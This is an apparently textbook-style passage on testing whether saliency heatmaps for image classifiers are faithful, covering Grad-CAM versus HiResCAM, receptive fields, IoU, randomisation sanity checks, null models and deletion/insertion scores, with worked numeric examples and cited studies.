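The attention map is brightest over the sofa, which contributes nothing to the "dog" score. It shows the cat as weak evidence, although the cat counts against "dog". The map would be the same for "cat", because the attention weights aren't specific to any class.

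A real transformer has many attention layers, usually with several sets of weights in each. By the later layers, the list for a patch over the dog also contains information from the rest of the photograph, so strong attention to that patch needn't mean that the dog itself was important. Each layer also adds its result to the existing list, and the information carried forward through this bypass doesn't appear in the attention weights. Eshghi and colleagues warn that attention alone is not an explanation, and name these bypasses as one complication.

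The review describes several ways to make an attention map specific to one class. Some methods pass the class score back through the attention layers and divide it among the patches. Others train the network with a separate class token for every class, so that the attention weights for "dog" and "cat" can differ. This requires changing the network, as CAM did in 2015. According to the review, keeping the map specific to one class, suppressing the background, and matching patches to pixels remain difficult, including for the newer methods it covers. For CLIP, the heatmap also depends on the wording of the text prompt, so "a dog" and "a boxer on a sofa" can produce different heatmaps from the same activations.

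## Checking that the highlighted region is one the network used

Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the photograph that had no effect on the class score, because it averages each channel's gradients into a single weight. A grid of four cells is enough to show how this happens.

### One weight for a whole map

Suppose a network has one channel in its last convolutional layer, with a 2 × 2 activation map. The final layer has a separate "dog" weight for each cell instead of averaging the map, so the gradient of the dog score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight. The channel responds equally strongly at the top left, where the photograph shows a dog, and at the bottom right, where it shows a cat. As before, a slash separates the top row of a grid from the bottom row.

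| Step | Final layer ignores the cat | Cat counts against "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 2, 0 / 0, 2 | 2, 0 / 0, 2 |
| Final layer's weights | 3, 0 / 0, 0 | 3, 0 / 0, −1 |
| Dog score | 6 | 4 |
| Average weight | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5, 0 / 0, 1.5 | 1, 0 / 0, 1 |
| HiResCAM | 6, 0 / 0, 0 | 6, 0 / 0, −2 |

If the final layer gives the cat no weight, the activation over it could rise from 2 to 200 and the dog score would still be 6. Grad-CAM still gives both corners the same value, and at 200 it would make the cat a hundred times brighter than the dog. If the cat counts against "dog", Grad-CAM highlights it as evidence for the class even though it lowers the score by 2. ReLU doesn't remove the cat from the map, because averaging the gradients has already made its value positive.

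Weights like these are plausible. If the dogs in the training photographs usually stand in the middle, activity in the corners helps little in predicting the label, and training may leave the weights there close to zero.

HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

M(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

ReLU and rescaling follow as usual. Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* after noticing that a single weight can only brighten, dim or reverse an activation map as a whole. The network's own weights can affect different cells of the map differently.

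They also prove a guarantee for networks in which a single layer of weights follows the last convolutional layer. Such a network calculates the class score as

S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) + b

where b is a constant. The gradient for each activation is wₖ(i, j), so the HiResCAM map consists of exactly the products that the network adds up. Before ReLU, its cells total the class score minus the constant. In the right-hand column of the table, 6 − 2 gives the dog score of 4, whereas the Grad-CAM cells total 2, which doesn't correspond to anything the network calculated.

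The guarantee doesn't cover networks with several layers after the last convolution, such as AlexNet and VGG. In those networks, saturation can make HiResCAM's map misleading. In the earlier example of the two ears, both gradients were zero, so HiResCAM would leave the ears dark.

### How far the maps differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They altered two standard networks, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, so that each ended in one layer with a separate weight for every cell. They measured the L2 distance between each heatmap and the locations that the network used, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all cells.

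Grad-CAM's average distance for cats was 2.24 with the altered DenseNet and 2.34 with the altered ResNet. It was 1.47 and 2.57 for dogs, and much lower for sofas, at 0.71 and 0.63. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class with both networks.

The experiment had to produce those zeros, because Draelos and Carin define the locations the network used by the products of weights and activations, and those products are the HiResCAM map. Only the Grad-CAM figures are informative, and they measure how much the two methods disagree. For scale, two 7 × 7 maps that differ by 0.3 in every cell are 2.1 apart.

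They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps without saying which method had produced each one. Five workers answered each question. For dogs, 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's highlighted area bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger. Workers also judged Grad-CAM more focused on the dog, by 53% to 26%. Grad-CAM also led on both questions for cats, by smaller margins of 52% to 23% for size and 49% to 25% for focus. For potted plants, HiResCAM's area more often looked bigger.

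In a network where Grad-CAM demonstrably departs from the network's calculation, people tended to think its heatmaps fitted the dog better. Someone choosing between the methods by eye would often pick the less faithful one.

### A network cut off from the bottom of the photograph

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, designed a test that doesn't use HiResCAM to define the right answer. They trained a variant of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, using ImageNet. Throughout training, they kept all weights connecting the lowest nine rows of this grid to the next layer at zero.

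The receptive fields of the five remaining rows still include pixels from well below those rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the photograph and showed that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

The restricted network is still a reasonable classifier. Its top prediction is correct for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. The correct label is among its top five predictions for 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. The researchers attribute the small loss to objects usually being in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

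They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The joined images have an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the blind strip, where any highlighting is a mistake.

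Their measure is the L2 norm of the heatmap inside the strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap, multiplied by 100. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The score is easy to misread as a percentage of the highlighted area. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49, because the strip is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
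|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Same value everywhere | 49 | 49 |

Grad-CAM favours the upper animal, since its score of 22 is well below 49, but it also highlights an animal that cannot have influenced the answer. Its score varies a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM does no better than an even tint, which is unsurprising because it ignores the class.

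Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but both give each channel one weight for the whole grid, so they can't dim the lower animal without dimming the upper one too. The problem therefore comes from using a single weight per channel, however the method calculates it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a related result for a small network with random weights, in which one layer is cut off from the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the photograph isn't black, including in the half that the network doesn't use. The proof applies only before training, but the experiment showed the same problem in a trained network.

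HiResCAM scores 0 because the gradients in the nine disconnected rows are zero. For the same reason, its heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although pixels down to row 170 can affect the score. The five connected rows cover the top 80 pixel rows when the program stretches them over the photograph, and smoothing extends the colour to row 88. A dog's chest in row 120 can raise the score only through a cell further up, and HiResCAM colours the area under that cell instead of the chest. A dark area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the pixels there.

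Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, reached a similar result with a different setup. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a square, ran each through the convolutional layers separately, and connected each class score to only one of them. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, even though only the top left one could affect the score being examined. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, did not have this problem.

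One of the networks Rao and colleagues used was a ResNet-152, which normally averages each activation map over the whole grid of photographs. They limited the averaging to one photograph at a time. Without that change, Grad-CAM's averaging would have done no harm.

### Where the two methods agree

Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have global average pooling directly after the last convolutional layer, as does the textbook's small dogs-versus-cats network. This makes the gradient the same in every cell of a map, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at this layer after rescaling, so they had to alter their networks to compare the methods.

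| What follows the last convolutional layer | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree there? | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one layer of weights (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Yes | To both |
| One layer with a weight for every cell | Not in general | To HiResCAM |
| Several layers with weights for every cell (AlexNet, VGG) | Not in general | To neither |

For an ordinary ResNet, switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer doesn't change the map. It can matter at an earlier layer, because the later convolutions can make the same activation affect the class score differently depending on its location. The pytorch-grad-cam library includes both methods, so the user can compute both maps and compare them. If they differ noticeably, Grad-CAM has lost information by averaging the gradients across locations.

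The difference may be small. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which applies image classifiers to pictures of malicious programs, calls it negligible and uses only Grad-CAM for its measurements. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring from the air, uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM instead, because the animals are often small or partly hidden and averaging loses spatial detail.

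*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) works out how much Grad-CAM discards by averaging gradients. It puts a layer's gradients into a table G, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. When the activations change slightly, the change in the class score is approximately the sum of each activation's change times its gradient. Grad-CAM replaces every gradient in a column with the column's average.

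They compare this with all tables that combine one spatial pattern with one weight per channel. The best such table has the smallest worst-case error for a change in the activations of a given size. Grad-CAM always uses a flat pattern, and they prove that its worst-case error is never smaller than the best table's. The two errors are equal only if a flat pattern is the strongest one in G, as it is before average pooling. In the example where the final layer ignores the cat, the squared gradients total 9 and the squares of the four averaged values total 2.25, so Grad-CAM keeps a quarter of the squared total.

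Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, keeps only the strongest few patterns in G. It falls between Grad-CAM, which assumes a flat pattern, and HiResCAM, which keeps everything. With a single layer, its maps of brain scans were 2.19 times as concentrated on tumours as an even tint would be, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. But even the five strongest patterns contain only 63–69% of the squared gradients, and the method used at most three. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up some fidelity to the class score for a more concentrated map. HiResCAM, by contrast, reproduces the effect of small changes exactly.

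### From 49 cells to a smooth picture

Even when a heatmap follows the network's arithmetic exactly, it has only one value for each cell of pixels. If the grid is 7 × 7 and each cell is 32 pixels wide, the program has to turn 49 numbers into 50,176 pixel values.

The program usually enlarges the activation map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cell centres, with closer centres counting more. If one cell has the value 1 and its right-hand neighbour has the value 0, the overlay falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the 32 pixels between their centres. The program draws the same slope between these values whatever the image shows, so a gradual fade along a dog's back doesn't show that the evidence weakens gradually towards the tail. The highest point is always at the centre of a cell, so a peak on the dog's nose rather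 than its eye may only reflect the position of the grid.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction. A smaller object can fit between the cell centres, and then no choice of weights can put the peak on it. In their experiments, adding a finer grid began to help when objects were smaller than a threshold between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

On a 7 × 7 grid, four cells are about 8% of the photograph. A pet that fills nearly half the frame, as in the Oxford-IIIT set, covers about 22 cells, but its name tag may cover much less than one. A heatmap from the last layer can therefore reasonably show that the evidence lay on the pet, but not that it lay on the tag.

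In the brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a grid cell on average, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. The figure was 7.3% for SVD-Fusion CAM with one layer, and 27.7% when it also used an earlier layer with a 30 × 30 grid. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, adding an earlier layer improved the result by 21.4 percentage points for objects that covered less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those that covered more than 35%. Eshghi and colleagues warn, however, that high-resolution methods can amplify noise.

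A finer grid also leaves the receptive field as it is. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in pixels:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, and s is how far each earlier layer moves its window at each step. For the small dogs-versus-cats network, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 4 + 16 + 8 + 32 = 78 pixels, the value given earlier for its last convolutional layer.

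For ResNet-50, the code published with the article gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Every cell in the 7 × 7 grid, even one in a corner, can therefore depend on every pixel. In principle, the cell over a dog at the top left could be active partly because of a cat at the bottom right.

Pixels far from the centre of a unit's receptive field usually influence the unit much less than pixels near the centre. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence follows a bell curve and that only a fraction of the receptive field has a real effect. This helps explain why heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" so often highlight the correct animal.

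The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the match between a cell and the pixels beneath it as an assumption of CAM. It describes heatmaps for DeepLab, another image network, that show a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place. The pattern comes from the shape of the receptive field. The book says it is unclear whether the assumption holds for transformers.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes a different way of enlarging the grid. Each cell spreads its value over the photograph in a bell shape that matches its effective receptive field, so distant cells can contribute to a pixel. This shows more accurately where a cell's information came from, without suggesting that the cell depends only on its own square. Like ordinary enlargement, it can't show which pixels within the bell mattered for a particular photograph.

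### Why a good fit to the animal is not evidence

Many researchers judge heatmaps by how well they match a hand-drawn outline or box around the object. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both the highlighted and outlined regions divided by the area in at least one of them. If the dog covers 20 cells and the heatmap highlights 15, of which 12 are on the dog, the IoU is 12/23, or 52%.

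Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to decide whether an explanation is correct. For the network that recognises dogs by their leads, a faithful heatmap would get a low IoU, while one that wrongly highlighted the whole dog would get a high IoU. The measure is least reliable for faulty classifiers, which people most need explanations for. Asking people how well a heatmap fits the object has the same weakness.

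In their own results on the altered ResNet-34, HiResCAM had a lower average IoU than Grad-CAM, 29.1% to 31.8%, although it matched the network's calculation exactly. For dogs alone, HiResCAM was slightly ahead, at 38.5% to 38.0%.

In their view, IoU is legitimate when a proof shows that a method is faithful to a given type of network. The map's overlap with the outlines then reflects what the classifier uses, and a low value suggests that the network relies on the background or on other objects. This reasoning is sound if the objects are large enough for the grid, since even a faithful map with cells 32 pixels wide will overlap badly with a small cat.

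Rao and colleagues describe a case where an accurate map may highlight a dog of the wrong breed. They put dogs of two breeds in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid of photographs, this time without disconnecting anything. The network classified the dogs correctly when they were shown separately. But in the combined picture, features of the second dog influenced the score for the first dog's breed. A map that faithfully showed this influence would score lower on a test that expects all the highlighting to be on the first dog.

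Measures of fit can also contradict each other. Objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs used by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues cover 44% of the image on average. The two-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM typically placed 78.3% of the heatmap's total value inside the box around the object, compared with 64.5% for Grad-CAM++. But Grad-CAM++ scored much higher on IoU, 42.8% against 26.1%, because a diffuse map fills more of a large box. Researchers could make either method look better by reporting only one of these measures.

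Some researchers still treat a map's match with an object's outline as evidence that the network used the highlighted region. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists IoU, which measures the overlap between the two areas, as a measure of fidelity, alongside tests that remove pixels and rerun the network. It also includes the pointing game, which checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

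Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localization and faithfulness separately. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours, once normally and once with an extra objective that favoured Grad-CAM maps that moved with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The extra objective made the maps fit the tumours better. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total value inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

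To test faithfulness, they altered the scans in the order given by the heatmap. A deletion test removes the brightest pixels first and records how quickly the probability of the class falls. Lower scores are better, and the score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. An insertion test restores the brightest pixels first, and its score, for which higher is better, improved from 0.73 to 0.78. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. On this evidence, the better fit did not consistently improve faithfulness.

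The study covers one dataset and one kind of network, and the changes in the deletion and insertion scores are small compared with the variation between groups of patients. It also compares two different networks, so the extra objective may have changed what the classifier used as well as how the heatmap looked. Still, Akter and colleagues computed their maps at the last block of a standard ResNet-50, which is followed by average pooling, so Grad-CAM's averaging is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

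Deletion and insertion tests use half-erased photographs, which are unlike anything in the training data, and their results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For a single photograph of a dog, a useful check is to cover the highlighted region with grey, then with a blur, then with a piece of the background, and to do the same to an equally large region elsewhere. If the dog score falls much further for the highlighted region every time, the network probably used something there.

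## Testing whether a heatmap depends on the trained network

Covering parts of a photograph checks one heatmap at a time, and the user has to decide what to cover them with. A simpler check to run first is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. A network with random weights can't tell a dog from a sofa, so if its heatmap for "dog" looks the same as before, the picture doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

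In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into two tests, one that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises the training labels.

### Random weights

In the first test, the program replaces the final layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights are left. In a second version, it randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

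The change in the maps was measured in four ways. The first two are rank correlations, one using the signed pixel values and one using their absolute values. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The third measure, SSIM, compares brightness and contrast in small neighbourhoods, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

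Ignoring signs can greatly change the rank correlation between two maps. Suppose a map has the values 4, 3, −2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, −3, 2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 0.2 with signs, but 1 without them because the maps become identical. A tool that ignores signs would draw the same picture both times, although two of the four pixels have switched between supporting and opposing the class.

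Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which produced the combined picture for "tiger cat" that showed stripes, pointed ears and eyes, also failed.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and then multiplies in a similar way. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, both methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation also remained high when ignoring the signs of the values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

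Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs on a dark background, so two maps have much in common even when their blobs are in different places.

A single random draw can also mislead. In the earlier worked example, one channel had an activation of 4 over a dog and another had 2 over a cat. If the random weights for "dog" happen to be 1 and 0.5, the heatmap's values are 4 and 1, and the dog is still brighter. If the weights are −1 and 1, only the cat remains after ReLU. Repeating the test with, say, 20 sets of random weights is therefore better, and it takes little time because none of the networks needs training.

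Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Eigen-CAM maps barely change when the final layers have random weights, as expected of a method that ignores the class. More surprisingly, LayerCAM was also largely insensitive to those weights. LayerCAM discards negative gradients, so with random weights it still adds up many of the activations with a positive sign, probably producing something close to an average of the activation maps. Yet in the same study's brain scans, LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of cases, more often than for any other established method. Anyone choosing a method by that score would have picked one whose maps depend little on the classifier's final weights.

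### Random labels

For the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training photographs and trains a new network on them. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels without learning what makes a picture a "dog". Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to match more than 95% of the shuffled labels, while accuracy on new images stayed at the level of guessing.

If a map stays the same when the network is trained on random labels, it can't be explaining the link between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If training the network with them doesn't change the map for a scan, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

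This test used only images of digits and clothes. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Maps from the two methods that multiply by the input again kept the input's outline, though many of their values changed sign. An analyst who looked only at the pictures could easily have mistaken those maps for legitimate explanations.

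For a small dogs-versus-cats classifier, this test means one more training run. It is much less practical for an ImageNet classifier.

### The edge detector

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, without any training, network or list of classes. Given a photograph of a dog on a plain carpet, it draws the ears, the muzzle and the outline of the body, which are the parts a person would expect to matter for "dog". Adebayo and colleagues compared such drawings with the maps from several methods and found them strikingly similar. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar, and they were also the ones that hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized.

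Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny network that has one 3 × 3 convolution, a ReLU step and a final sum. Each pixel falls within nine positions of the convolution's window. Its gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it in the positions where the result is positive. In an even area, such as a wall, all nine results have the same sign, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. Along the dog's outline, some results are positive and others negative, so the gradients differ and the outline appears whatever the weights are. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

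If a method multiplies the gradients by the input, a handwritten digit stands out in the heatmap even if the gradients are noise, because the background pixels are zero and so the product is zero there too.

### Does a failed test condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then look alike even if the method works correctly. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have a single object in the middle.

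To separate the method from the task, they designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes, the one that included "espresso", so the network had to learn to ignore the other photograph. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and an ordinary ImageNet network highlighted both photographs.

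This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on training. But the method still isn't safe to use on an ordinary classifier, where its maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were almost identical. Yona and Greenfeld also compared only two methods, and they judged the maps by eye. They conclude more broadly that the randomisation test may be too weak to tell methods apart, because nearly all of them might pass on a suitable task. Chaszczewicz (2023) similarly concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failure is specific to a particular combination of method, network and task. For a pet classifier, a photograph with a dog at one side and a cat at the other is therefore a better test image than a portrait of a dog.

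A convolutional network's architecture gives its output some order even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues note that other researchers have used untrained convolutional networks to remove noise from images. A map that changes little when the weights are randomised may therefore contain information about the architecture, but not about what the network learned.

A method could also pass mainly because random weights made its maps noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, and that this effect depends on how one draws the weights. The paper found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

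*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the vision transformer it proposed. The maps from before and after randomisation were more similar under ordinary (Pearson) correlation than under rank correlation, which is another reason to report more than one measure. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would also draw a different picture for every set of weights and pass the test. Grad-CAM passes too, yet it highlighted animals in a strip of the photograph that could not affect the network's output.

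### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. Hartman's *Dead Salmons of Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in an interactive notebook that correlates thousands of points of pure noise with an imaginary task. About 5% of the points pass the usual significance threshold, which would be about 500 false discoveries among 10,000 points.

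Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. They use "dead salmon" for an analysis that explains a system by describing something the system is known not to contain. Plausible heatmaps from random networks are one of their examples.

Users of heatmap tools can easily repeat the original mistake. Someone who tries 19 methods on each of four layers gets 76 pictures, and a few may match the dog's face by luck. Correcting for the number of attempts helps with lucky matches, but it doesn't rule out an effect that is much larger than chance would produce yet no larger than in a network with random weights.

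Méloux and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in each layer of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was distinguishable from those in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Some information about the sentiment passes through a network whether or not it has been trained. Similarly, a photograph of a dog keeps its outline in the activations of a random convolutional network, so the right comparison for a heatmap is another heatmap from such a network.

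The random networks serve as a null model, which produces the results one would expect if the claim were false. The user chooses a number T that measures the claim, calculates it for the trained network and for B random ones, and works out

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

In this invented example, the claim is that a classifier has learned to rely on dogs' heads. T could be the share of the heatmap's total value inside the head box, averaged over 200 photographs from the Oxford-IIIT set. Suppose T is 48% for the trained network and between 22% and 41% for 20 random ones. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 random networks. If T were instead the share inside the outline of the whole body, the trained network might reach 70%, with six of the random networks as high or higher, so p would be 7/21, or 0.33. Heatmaps that cover the dog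 are not evidence of learning here, because the dog fills much of the frame.

T needs to be chosen carefully. For heatmaps, Méloux and colleagues suggest the correlation between a map's values and the measured effects of changing the input or the network. A perfectly faithful method would reach a correlation of 1 on the trained network and on every random one, because it would describe them all correctly, so p would be 1. This T is useful for measuring faithfulness, but comparing its value on the trained network with its values on random networks can't show that a method is faithful.

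Researchers can test different questions with other null models, such as by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the network saved partway through training. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which null model they used. Their own experiments cover only language models and simple classifiers trained on activations, so the evidence about heatmaps comes from earlier work such as the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

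They also call the comparison with random networks a low bar. They worry more that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. In their smallest example, two units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays correct when B is switched off, which fits "the network uses A". It also stays correct when A is switched off, which fits "the network uses B". To separate these explanations from the right one, one has to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which would not happen if the network used only B. Two channels that both detect dogs' ears could cause the same confusion, and comparing with a random network or testing more photographs would not resolve it.

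### Scores from changing the photograph

The next group of tests keeps the trained network and changes the image. Deletion tests, such as the one on the brain tumour classifiers, remove a heatmap's brightest pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the usual convention of replacing deleted pixels with black. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, so lower is better.

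Here are invented results for a photograph with a dog in the middle. The first row shows the results when pixels are removed in the order given by a heatmap, the second when they are removed in random order, and the third when they are removed from the centre outwards.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
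| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Centre first | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The area is the sum of the four middle values and half of each end value, divided by the number of steps. For the heatmap, that is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02)/5 = 0.27. The heatmap does much better than random order, but removing the centre first does just as well and uses no information from the network. Random order is therefore too easy a comparison when the pets are centred.

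An insertion test restores the brightest pixels first, usually starting from a blurred copy of the photograph.

Average drop, introduced with Grad-CAM++, measures how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted part of the photograph is kept. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.54, the drop is 0.36/0.90, or 40%. A rise counts as zero, and the score is the average over many photographs. Lower is better, but a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph intact and gets a perfect score of 0. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues don't report this score, citing a flaw that other researchers identified.

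*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, reports an average drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ over 200 leaf photographs. The real heatmaps did better than a random control map on insertion and average drop. The paper describes these two scores as more informative than deletion when a leaf fills most of the picture. That may be right, but it is safer to decide which scores count before seeing the results.

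### What the altered photographs do to the score

Half-erased photographs differ from the images the network was trained on, so the probability may fall because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of evidence. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a program blacks out exactly the pixels of a cat, the hole is cat-shaped, and a network that recognises outlines could still classify the image as a cat.

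One remedy is to retrain the network. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the researcher removes the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap from every training photograph and trains a new network on the results. Because the new network has been trained on photographs with missing pixels, a sharp fall in its accuracy means that those pixels were important. But ROAR tests a heatmap method as a whole and can't assess a single heatmap. It also requires many training runs, and the new network may rely on different evidence from the network the user wants to explain.

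ROAD, which Eshghi and colleagues list as a "remove-and-debias" score, avoids retraining the network. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area harder to see. The user still has to assume that the network handles these filled-in areas normally.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, compared ways of replacing the deleted areas and found that the results depend on the choice. For vision transformers, it favors leaving the pixels unchanged and blocking the network's attention to the patches in those areas, which separated the heatmap methods more clearly.

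Deletion and insertion tests are also limited because they require one fixed order of pixels. If the best single patch for recognising a dog is its nose, but the best pair of patches is the two ears, no order can start with the best patch and also have the best pair in its first two places. Møller and colleagues show that the order with the best insertion score gives the best set at every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one.

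They then train a second network to produce maps that maximise the insertion score. This is a reasonable use of the score, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful, so their other tests matter more. These include a randomisation test, which their method passes.

### Rankings that change with the score

If these scores all measured faithfulness, they should agree on which methods are better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes such as dogs and cats. They compared four pixel attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images.

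When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the best-scoring method depended on the colours that replaced them. Gradient times input scored best with the dataset's average colour, and a method called SHAP scored best with random colours. The test was also run with the least relevant pixels removed first, where a better map should make the probability fall more slowly. The ranking reversed, and the edge detector and one other method scored best.

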